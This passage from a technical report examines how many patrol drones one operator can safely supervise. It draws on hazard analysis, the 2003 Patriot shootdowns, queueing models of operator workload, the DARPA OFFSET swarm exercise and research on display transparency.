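| Follow a person | The drone loses an intruder before the guards arrive | The drone leaves a stretch that no other drone can cover (H2) | The drone leaves before its neighbour has moved across (H2) | It stops before the guards arrive, or continues until its own stretch has gone unwatched too long (H2) |

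None of the listed hazards covers the two entries under "Missing" or the case in which a drone stops following an intruder before the guards arrive, so the analysts need to add a fourth, H4: the guards lack current information about an intruder the patrol has found. Each entry also has to describe the real circumstances, not the operator's mistaken view of them. The last step covers the reasons for the operator's mistake.

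In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021) applied the method to one operator who approves or rejects plans for several drones. From an abstract model, they identified 130 ways for things to go wrong and derived 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. In some of the 130, approval comes too late. A plan may become urgent while it waits, and the operator is not alerted. The software may also replace its plan so often that the operator can never finish reviewing one. On the patrol, an operator who needs 20 seconds to judge a plan would never approve any if a new version arrived every 15 seconds.

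Freezing the plan for 20 seconds would solve that problem but could cause another on the same list, in which the situation changes between approval and execution. The software would then have to check that the facts behind the plan still hold just before it acts. STPA deliberately considers the worst case and does not show how likely any of the 130 scenarios is. A base can rank them by the losses they lead to, but it needs tests and service records to learn how often they occur.

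### Three drones and one sighting

The last step is to find the causes. Suppose an update lets the patrol's recognition software suggest "likely intruder" as well as "person". One night, three guards on foot take a detour outside the fence, and drone 3's software labels them "likely intruder". Drone 3 sends the label and the position to the rest of the team. Drones 4 and 5 fly over, but their cameras show only three blurred shapes. Their software would have suggested "person" from those images alone, but it counts a teammate's label as evidence, so it also suggests "likely intruder". Drones 4 and 5 send their labels back to drone 3, which increases its software's confidence. The operator sees that three drones agree and approves a report to an armed unit.

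Some assumed figures show how misleading this agreement is. Suppose one in ten groups on that stretch at night are intruders and the rest are guards, and the software gives the label to 80% of intruders and 20% of guards. One label then multiplies the odds of intruders by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. Three independent labels would raise the odds to 64:9, or 88%. If drones 4 and 5 only repeated the first label, the probability is still 31%, but an operator who took the three labels on the screen as independent would put it at 88%.

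No component has failed. Drone 3's error is within its specified error rate, the radios delivered every message, and the display correctly showed three drones with the same label. The report also meets the earlier requirement, because the operator approved it with a live image and a fresh position on the screen.

Sharing detections is a normal design choice. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river-rescue system in which a drone that is confident enough that it has found a victim starts tracking and tells all the others. This makes sense when someone may be drowning and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. If several drones report a victim, they must work out whether they have found the same person, and people may have to help when positions are inaccurate. On the patrol, inaccurate positions could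 lead the drones to count three guards as nine intruders. In the rescue system, the human's answer also goes to every drone, so a mistaken confirmation would spread as widely as a mistaken detection.

The analysis of the three guards leads to four requirements:

1. *Every label shall carry the identity of the camera that produced it and the time of the image. The software shall not raise its confidence in a label because another drone has repeated it.*
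2. *The display shall show the operator how many separate observations support a label, not how many drones hold it.*
3. *Before offering a report for approval, the software shall compare the people's position with guard positions no more than 60 seconds old. If any guard's position is missing or older, it shall block the report until the operator has checked with the guard post.*
4. *When the operator corrects a label, every drone shall discard the old label and reject any copy that arrives later.*

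A tester can check the first two by covering the cameras of drones 4 and 5 and repeating the incident. If the display shows more than one observation, the software fails the test. Even when the cameras are uncovered, the drones use identical recognition software, so the operator should not treat their observations as fully independent.

The third requirement takes time. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, warns that errors can build up as they spread through a team whose members depend on one another, but also that checking information can take too long in a fast-moving operation. If the call to the guard post takes a minute, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time, and a base can plan for that. The requirement also creates new hazards, since a guard's transmitter can fail and an intruder can steal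 one. Analysts therefore have to repeat the analysis after each design change. Designers should never treat a missing signal as proof that someone is hostile.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew, although people were supervising the automation both times.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They received no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer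 automatically. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so it could not independently confirm the label. In the patrol example, repeated labels mislead the operator in the same way.

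The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture and had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The three minutes given by The Cove, an Australian Army website, run from the aircraft's classification to its destruction. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

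A precaution taken after this accident contributed to the next one. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. A battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. This was mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would be safe in one mode while the system is in another. Repeating the four-part check on the "ready" command after the procedure changed could have exposed the danger.

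The inquiries identified different causes. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, airspace planning and the IFF fault. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, named three shortfalls: unreliable IFF, poor sharing of the air picture, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the conditions. A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, considered that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), had already traced the problem to earlier decisions. Operational tests had revealed misclassifications, but the information never reached operator training.

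The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. If a classifier mislabelled one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The same problem arises at a base perimeter, where guards and walkers far outnumber intruders.

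The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley also recommended effective human supervision in 2007, but was less hopeful ten years later, arguing that people are very poor at staying vigilant over a system that is nearly always right. The evidence supports both positions. The crews needed more influence over the system, but a button to approve launches would not have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado see that it was mislabelled.

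The comparison with the patrol has limits. Patriot crews faced missiles and had about a minute to respond, while guards usually have more time when a person approaches a fence, and the patrol's drones carry no weapons. Patriot's criteria were explicit, so engineers could have tightened them for Iraq, whereas recognition software trained on images has no explicit criteria to correct. Neither accident involved machines dividing up work among themselves. Two accidents in one war also cannot give an error rate for any other system.

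### When control is shared

The patrol has one operator, but a colleague may step in during a busy alarm. Leveson and Thomas note that two people in parallel control can each stop a dangerous operation quickly, but each may also assume the other is dealing with a problem. Suppose one operator sends drone 5 to the fence while the other recalls it to charge. Either order is safe alone, so an analysis of one operator's commands would miss the conflict. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* extends STPA to such combinations by looking for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes that an earlier analysis had missed. A sensible rule for the patrol is that only one named operator may give each drone tasks, while either operator may stop any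 drone.

A shift change transfers authority over all eight drones at once. The outgoing operator may know that the people labelled "intruders" by the east fence are guards who will be out until three o'clock, while the incoming operator sees only the label. The outgoing operator should keep control until the incoming operator has gone through every drone's task, mode and open labels. At 20 seconds per drone, this takes 160 seconds, which the base has to allow for in the rota.

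Trainees in a Norwegian military programme were sometimes confused about authority even when managing only up to three drones. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) analyses sessions from February 2024 in which trainees swapped two roles, one for the mission and one for the aircraft. They sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, especially when they swapped roles, and this delayed tasks. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" sometimes caused them to miss other information. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when links failed or batteries ran low, but operators were unsure whether a drone would continue its task. These findings come from the defence institute that runs the programme, without an outside investigation or a count of how often each problem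 occurred.

Mode confusion is also harder to avoid with a team. With just two modes per drone, eight drones can be in 256 combinations. Suppose the operator lets drone 6 follow people automatically during an alarm and forgets to switch this mode off. Hours later, the operator assigns the drone to the gate, and it leaves to follow a passing walker. Before the operator confirms an order, the display should show what the order will do in the drone's current mode.

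Operators cannot count on the software to report every problem, either. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force. Each described one occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight. Three were dealing with a fault the system had not yet reported, and two were correcting an input error. All nine had worked in crews, and the researchers asked only about events that did not end badly, so the interviews cannot show how often pilots notice too late. The patrol's operator looks at each drone for 20 seconds in every 240, and so has fewer chances to notice a problem.

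Working with another unit's drones adds a further hazard, because their software may follow different rules. On the patrol, "unidentified" can mean only that the operator was too busy to answer within a minute. If the other unit's software treats "unidentified" as "hostile until shown otherwise", it will display a threat just because the patrol's operator missed a request, even though both systems are working as specified. The two units therefore need to agree on what each label means and what the receiver may do with it, and then test the exchange with both systems running. Until then, the patrol should send the other unit only reports that the patrol's operator has approved.

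## Deciding how many drones one operator can supervise

Approving every target report protects the guards but uses the operator's time. A one-minute call to the guard post takes as much attention as three routine checks. Before settling on eight drones, the base has to compare the attention they need with the attention one person can give, both on a quiet night and during an alarm.

In some settings, the law sets the number. American civil rules for small drones prohibit one person from controlling more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations with AI. Armed forces and anyone with a waiver have to work out the number themselves.

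### From neglect time to fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* related it to how long a robot works on its own and how long a person spends dealing with it. The common version of their formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a drone performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to standard.

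The formula comes from following the operator through one cycle. The operator spends IT on the first drone and can then leave it alone for NT. In that time the operator can deal with NT/IT other drones, each of which needs IT. Counting the first drone as well gives:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Each patrol drone needs 20 seconds of attention in every 240, so its interaction time (IT) is 20 seconds and its neglect time (NT) is 220 seconds. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can supervise, is 220/20 + 1 = 12, so a team of eight appears to be well within one operator's capacity.

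But an operator with 12 drones would be busy every second of the shift, and could keep up only if each drone needed attention exactly when the previous check ended. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. On the patrol, 70% of 240 seconds is 168 seconds, which is enough for eight checks but not nine.

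Cummings and Mitchell also point out that drones have to wait for people. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it, which IT already includes. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone, or wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They add these last two delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

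If each interaction on the patrol involves 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out is 220/40 + 1 = 6.5. One operator can then supervise six drones, two fewer than the base has assigned.

To measure such waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the software in two 30-minute sessions, one quieter and one busier. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of text, while the most automated one armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In the busier session, waiting cut the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others. Problems that people had not noticed caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

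One version made things worse by highlighting periods when the operator was likely to be busy and recommending changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so a base cannot apply the measured waiting times to its own patrol.

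Another reason for overestimates is that operators do not know the true neglect time. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out, and the actual fan-out fell further below the robots' potential as the gap between the two times grew. If the patrol's operator distrusts the drones and checks each one every two minutes, NT is 100 seconds in practice and the fan-out is only six. An operator who left each drone for 340 seconds could in theory cover 18, but each drone would perform below standard for two minutes of every cycle.

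### What the average hides

Each patrol drone sends one request every four minutes, counting both routine checks and queries, so eight drones send two a minute. The operator takes 20 seconds to handle each request, so they can clear three a minute and are busy 67% of the time, just under the 70% warning level.

A simple queue model gives the average delay. It assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Handling times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. The operator handles one request at a time in order of arrival, and no request expires. If λ requests arrive per minute and the operator can clear μ per minute, the operator is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time. The average wait before handling starts is ρ/(μ − λ) minutes. For the patrol, this is (2/3)/(3 − 2) = 2/3 of a minute, or 40 seconds, although the operator is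 idle a third of the time. Requests still have to wait because some arrive close together, and the operator cannot use earlier idle time to deal with them.

The wait rises steeply as the base adds drones:

| Drones | Time the operator is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 10 seconds | 5% |
| 6 | 50% | 20 seconds | 11% |
| 8 | 67% | 40 seconds | 25% |
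| 10 | 83% | 100 seconds | 51% |
| 11 | 92% | 220 seconds | 71% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

The 20-second wait used to calculate the fan-out of 6.5 therefore fits a team of six. With eight drones the wait is 40 seconds, and the formula then gives 220/60 + 1, or about 4.7. Six is the largest team that doesn't exceed the fan-out calculated from its own wait. Deadlines are another reason to limit team size. The patrol allows 60 seconds for an identification, but in this model 37% of requests take longer than that from arrival to answer, so identifications that waited their turn would often miss that deadline.

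If an incident triples the requests to six a minute, the operator still clears only three, so the backlog grows by three a minute. After ten minutes, about 30 requests are waiting, and a new one will take ten minutes to get an answer. When the rate drops back to two a minute, the operator reduces the backlog by only one a minute, so clearing it takes half an hour.

The incident would barely change the operator's average workload for the shift. The patrol normally generates 960 requests in eight hours, and the incident adds 40. Handling all 1,000 would keep the operator busy 69% of the time, still below the warning level. A commander who saw only that figure would not know that the operator had been answering requests many minutes late for much of an hour.

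The model can overestimate or underestimate waiting times. If every request took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait on a quiet night would be 20 seconds instead of 40, and spacing out the routine checks would shorten it further. But one intruder can trigger requests from several drones at once, which makes waits longer. Operators under pressure may also skip routine checks, which shortens the queue but leaves part of the perimeter unsupervised. The base should replace the assumed rates with rates from its own trials, measured separately for incidents.

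### The OFFSET exercise

These calculations seem to conflict with the best-known field result, in which one person supervised a hundred robots. The result comes from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested swarms in mock towns on American bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answer yes. They belonged to the organisations that had built the swarm.

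The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, with symbols for the robots. Nobody steered individual robots in normal operation. The commander launched parts of a prepared plan or ordered a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and central software chose suitable robots nearby. Other people monitored safety and changed the drones' batteries.

The total of more than 100 included simulated robots. On 16 November, for example, the commander began with 81 real drones and 10 real ground vehicles, and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different machines. The researchers collected workload data in 12 shifts. Rain forced four of the shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated.

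To measure workload, the researchers used a chest strap that recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that recorded speech, and a meter that measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, with 60 or more classed as overload. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task. About every ten minutes, they also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

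Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. According to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the estimate crossed the threshold frequently but only for a few minutes at a time. Again, some periods were much worse than the average. On 16 November, when distinguished visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest continuous overload, on the following day, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, in which time eight or nine requests would arrive on the base patrol even without an incident.

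Commanders tended to become overloaded when the automation stopped helping. After a mass launch, robots blocked one another's paths, and the commander had to issue orders to free them. Choosing robots by hand also caused overload. The software sometimes mixed real and simulated robots, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The longest overload came during network and software failures. One commander recalled "flying blind", giving orders when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

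Only two people served as commanders. Both had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so their results do not show how a newly trained soldier would manage. The noise meter kept failing, some speech data was missing, and stress appeared to inflate the estimates of physical effort. The software was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft, so its threshold of 60 may not mark the point at which a swarm commander starts to make mistakes.

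### Why finishing the mission is not enough

Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a very large team because missions were completed and workload was mostly normal. Their exercise shows that a skilled developer can direct such a team through prepared plans and group orders. But the researchers did not count how many decisions were right or how many problems the commander noticed in time, so the exercise does not show that anyone supervised each decision well.

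A mission can succeed despite poor supervision if the software is usually right or its mistakes do no harm. For example, the patrol's operator might approve all 30 of a night's reports without looking at them, including one that labels a guard an intruder. If the other unit recognises the guard, the mission will still look successful. At Fort Campbell, mistakes also had less serious consequences than in combat, because a robot "neutralised" by a simulated enemy could return to service. Printed markers represented enemies and bystanders, and the software looked up what each marker meant, so the commander never had to decide from a blurred image whether a figure was a guard.

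A commander's workload can be low even during a complete loss of control. On the last day, both commanders worked together, and at about 14:35 they lost communication with the robots. Five minutes later, the researchers estimated the workload of the one commander they were measuring at 34, and that commander's own rating was the lowest of the shift. On 17 November, drones of one type began falling in high winds soon after launch, while the commander's display was receiving no data from them. The commander started the plan at 13:31 and could not begin recalling those drones until 13:37.

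To find out whether supervision works, the base should log when each request arrives, when the operator opens it and what has changed in between. It should also record whether the operator answered correctly, which depends partly on what the display shows. Workload measurements can help explain errors, but the base still needs to count them.

### When the team changes size

Drones break down, leave a patrol to charge or join from elsewhere, so the operator's workload changes during a shift. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of such changes, with 16 and 18 participants. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participant had to report its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

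Participants tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same. For example, going from 12 drones to 10 felt harder than watching 10 twice in a row. Small increases had the opposite effect, as if participants had been eased into the larger group. With changes of eight drones or more, these differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

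Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large jump resets the operator's mental state. This guess fits the ratings, which showed the reverse of their formal hypothesis that larger jumps would shift workload further from the baseline. They suggest that designers could deliberately use large changes to clear leftover workload. Doing this by adding drones would be unwise on a real patrol, given the loss of accuracy.

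The participants were members of the public recruited online. They only had to spot a missing dot, which real software could report by itself, and did not give orders or identify anyone. The "lingering" workload also lasted from one seven-second clip to the next, which is weak evidence of what happens in the hour after an alarm. A reasonable precaution is to bring drones in one or two at a time and not to give the operator extra work as soon as some drones leave.

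### Remedies and their costs

On a quiet night, adding a second operator cuts the average wait in the queue model from 40 seconds to 2.5 if both people answer requests from all eight drones. If each drone has only one named operator, to prevent conflicting orders, each person has four drones and a separate queue, and the average wait is 10 seconds. If an incident then adds four requests a minute to one queue, that operator receives five a minute and clears three, while the other is idle two-thirds of the time. Working together also takes effort. When the two OFFSET commanders shared the swarm, one felt that the workload had fallen, while the other felt it had risen because they had to talk more and work out who had caused what.

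Dividing the work by type may be easier. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving road vehicles and passed any that needed help to a separate remote operator. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could handle short surges to nine. Because they only monitored, the result does not show that one person can watch seven drones and also deal with their problems. The simulation was also set in a British suburb where nobody was trying to hide, as people may be in defence and security missions.

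Fewer drones mean less coverage. If eight drones pass every point of the perimeter once every three minutes, six at the same speed would need four minutes, the longest the commander allows any stretch to go unwatched. One operator still couldn't keep up with six drones if an incident tripled their normal requests to 4.5 a minute. The operator could handle a tripled rate from at most three drones, but that would leave gaps in the perimeter. Very small teams also had problems in the road-vehicle experiment, where people with three vehicles tended to micromanage and called for manual control when it was unnecessary.

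Limiting requests protects the operator's time but leaves some requests unanswered. During the tripled incident, keeping the average wait at 40 seconds would mean showing the operator only two of the six requests that arrive each minute. The other four would need a safe default, such as "unidentified". Merging duplicates is a less drastic way to reduce the load. Three drones that have found the same group should raise one request, provided the software can recognise that it is the same group. Prioritising urgent requests also helps. If a quarter of the requests are urgent and the operator takes those first, without breaking off a task already begun, urgent requests wait 16 seconds on average on a quiet night and the rest wait 48. However, this relies on the software to classify requests by urgency, and it may put an urgent one at the back.

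Automating routine work usually removes the easiest requests. Suppose half the patrol's requests take 10 seconds and the rest take 30. If the software handles all the short ones, the operator receives one request a minute instead of two, but the average wait falls only from 40 seconds to 30. In an incident that tripled the long requests, three would arrive each minute and the operator would clear two, so the backlog would still grow, though by one a minute instead of three. The operator would also see less of the ordinary patrol, which might make unusual events harder to recognise.

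*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested in simulation. A language model proposes steps for each task, formal rules govern the order in which tasks may happen, and the system asks the operator for help only at set events. It reduced operator interventions by 77% and physiological stress by 49%. Yet in an 11-minute mission with 40 robots, the single operator carried out 140 operations on the interface, one every 4.7 seconds on average. Some may have been single clicks, but the percentage reductions do not prove that one operator can manage the remaining load.

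Giving orders to groups instead of individual drones also saves time. In experiments for a doctoral thesis, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that group commands are necessary for very large teams but reduce the operator's ability to observe and direct individual members. For a patrol, this matters most when one drone behaves differently from the other seven.

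With adaptive autonomy, the software takes over tasks when it estimates that the operator is overloaded. Adams and colleagues report that in an earlier laboratory study, a system that adjusted its help to the same kind of workload estimate improved overall performance. But the OFFSET data show how such a system could go wrong. It might misclassify stress as physical effort and take over from an operator who was coping. It might also treat the calm after a lost connection as spare capacity and assign more drones.

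Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report for a Dutch research project on human-swarm teaming, warns that a mode that reallocates tasks under high workload can become the organisation's normal way of working. Operators may then remain formally responsible but no longer be able, in practice, to interrupt or disagree. On the patrol, adaptive software could reasonably take over spacing and battery checks, provided it notifies the operator each time. It should never take over the approval of target reports, because an overloaded operator is the most likely to miss the change.

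The base could keep eight drones under one operator on quiet nights if a colleague is close by and urgent requests go first. The colleague should come at the first confirmed alarm without waiting to be asked, because operators may not ask for help soon enough. On the OFFSET visitors' day, the commander's workload ratings were below the sensor estimates in eight of 13 comparisons. Handing over four drones at 20 seconds each takes 80 seconds, and at six requests a minute, another eight requests arrive in that time. The two operators can then clear six requests a minute, the same rate at which new ones arrive, so the backlog won't shrink until the software merges duplicates or holds back routine checks. If no colleague can come, the base needs a smaller drone team or a plan for which requests will go unanswered.

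## Designing what the operator sees and is asked to approve

An operator with enough time to consider a request can still answer it badly if the screen leaves out important information. In the incident with the three guards, nothing showed the operator that two of the three matching labels were copies of the first.

### What the operator needs to know

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's widely used theory divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues turned this into a list of what a machine should show the person supervising it. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains the list's three levels. The first covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes, the second the machine's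 reasons, and the third what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Researchers call a display that shows these things transparent.

Suppose drone 5 leaves its stretch of the perimeter for the gate. At the first level, the screen shows that it is going to the gate and will arrive in 40 seconds. The second level adds that the gate sensor has tripped and that drone 2, which is nearer, is busy at the fence. The third adds that the east side will go unwatched for about three minutes, and that the gate sensor has already given several false alarms in tonight's rain. Without the third level, the operator can't easily see that the move might not be worth leaving the east side unwatched. Chen and colleagues did not think all three levels were always necessary. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough.

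People who work with uncrewed vehicles want much the same. In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues asked 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations to design missions for a swarm. In the combined design, the operator sees each drone's task, location, intentions, battery and connection, and any uncertainty about what it has found. The system also keeps a log. A second person, the analyst, checks the detections. In the patrol, one operator does both jobs, so the screen has to help them manage the drones and judge what they find.

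### Whether more information leads to better decisions

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed team of simulated vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Each participant carried out eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans, the next added the software's reasoning, and the fullest also showed the uncertainties in that reasoning. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as an intelligence report made the recommendation wrong.

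The table uses the accuracy rates Bhaskara reports for this experiment. The first row comes from subtracting the reported gains, and the last column is an average of the two rates, weighted by the ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
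| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Seeing the reasons helped people with both good and bad advice. Seeing the uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice, which matters most when a patrol might report its own guards. Neither workload nor response time rose. But people soon learn to check advice that is wrong three times in eight. They get far fewer reminders to check when software is wrong one time in 20, which was Hawley's worry about Patriot.

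Later results are less uniform. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a base-defence task close to the patrol's. Displays with more information improved performance without a significant rise in workload, but people took longer to respond. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a fuller display helped people accept good advice but did not change how often they rejected bad advice. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave students advice that was wrong 20% of the time and found that more information made them faster but no more accurate. When the researchers pooled these results with those from their earlier experiments on the same task, more information did improve accuracy. The average benefit is probably real, but a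 buyer cannot assume that a particular display will provide it.

The way the display presents uncertainty may explain some of the differences. Mercado's participants read specific statements, for example that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the software also displayed whether its confidence was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and this did not improve accuracy. Unlike these general ratings, a specific statement gives the operator something to check. Bhaskara describes another experiment in which showing the software's reasons reduced mistaken acceptances, but adding the time of the report behind them cancelled the benefit. The patrol's requirements call for the age of every position, so the display should also calculate how far someone could have moved in that time. "18 seconds old, may have walked 27 metres"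 is easier to use than a time of day.

Long explanations can make it harder to follow what several drones are doing. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recorded search missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. When two drones changed their behaviour at once, 64% of the online workers who saw a short note beside each drone, such as "mist: flying lower and slower", understood both changes, compared with 48% of those who saw a detailed explanation box. Different people watched the two versions, so the gap is approximate.

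Letting operators ask for details does not fully solve this. Tatasciore's participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when they found a mission difficult, but not when a mistake carried a larger penalty. The patrol's display should therefore always show the few facts that could overturn a report, such as the nearest guard's position, and keep the rest one click away.

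A buyer should not choose a display by how much people like it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), showing uncertainty made an interface seem less usable but improved operators' performance. Participants in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reported less workload with AI support and mostly rated their trust in it between 4 and 5, but these ratings don't show whether they caught errors.

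### The whole group or each drone

As a team grows, a screen that shows every drone separately becomes crowded. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people two 35-second videos of 50 simulated drones. One showed each drone as a dot, and the other showed a heat map coloured by how densely the drones covered each area. The heat map scored higher for usability and acceptance. The type of display accounted for 18.5% of the variation in usability scores and 23.2% of the variation in acceptance scores, excluding stable differences between people (partial eta squared of 0.185 and 0.232). These are large effects by the usual conventions.

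However, these are effects on opinion, as the participants gave no orders and made no decisions. They also watched the dots before the heat map, so practice may have made the second video easier to follow. They preferred individual dots for detecting errors, which is much of a supervisor's job. A heat map can hide one drone that has stopped or flown the wrong way, because seven others still colour the area around it.

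With only eight drones, the patrol's display can show each one. A group view is still useful for coverage if it colours each stretch of the perimeter by the time since a camera last saw it, turning red as the four-minute limit approaches. Divband Soorati and colleagues later built a similar display, a "confidence map" that fades as information gets older. Their operator also uses the map to steer, since marking an area as uncertain attracts drones. This reduces the number of commands needed, but it mixes a record of what the drones have seen with what the operator wants them to do. A colleague taking over could not tell whether a faded area had gone unwatched or the previous operator had marked it, so the patrol should keep the two kinds of information in separate layers.

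Three-dimensional displays have their own difficulties. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones on a model landscape in a mixed-reality headset. The number of inspections per drone fell slightly from 5 to 10 drones and more steeply from 10 to 15. One pilot went back to a small flat map whenever it was hard to line things up in three dimensions. The pilots' ratings of their own awareness fell as workload rose, but their answers to factual questions about the mission showed no such clear pattern. Self-ratings are therefore a poor substitute for pausing a simulation and asking operators factual questions, such as what a particular drone is doing.

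Warnings do not have to appear on the screen. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual warnings with touch signals. Touch signals, alone or combined with visual warnings, raised people's ratings of their own awareness without adding workload. On the patrol, a vibration could mark the few alerts that cannot wait, but a base would first have to check that it helps operators notice more, rather than just feel better informed.

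### Showing what will happen next

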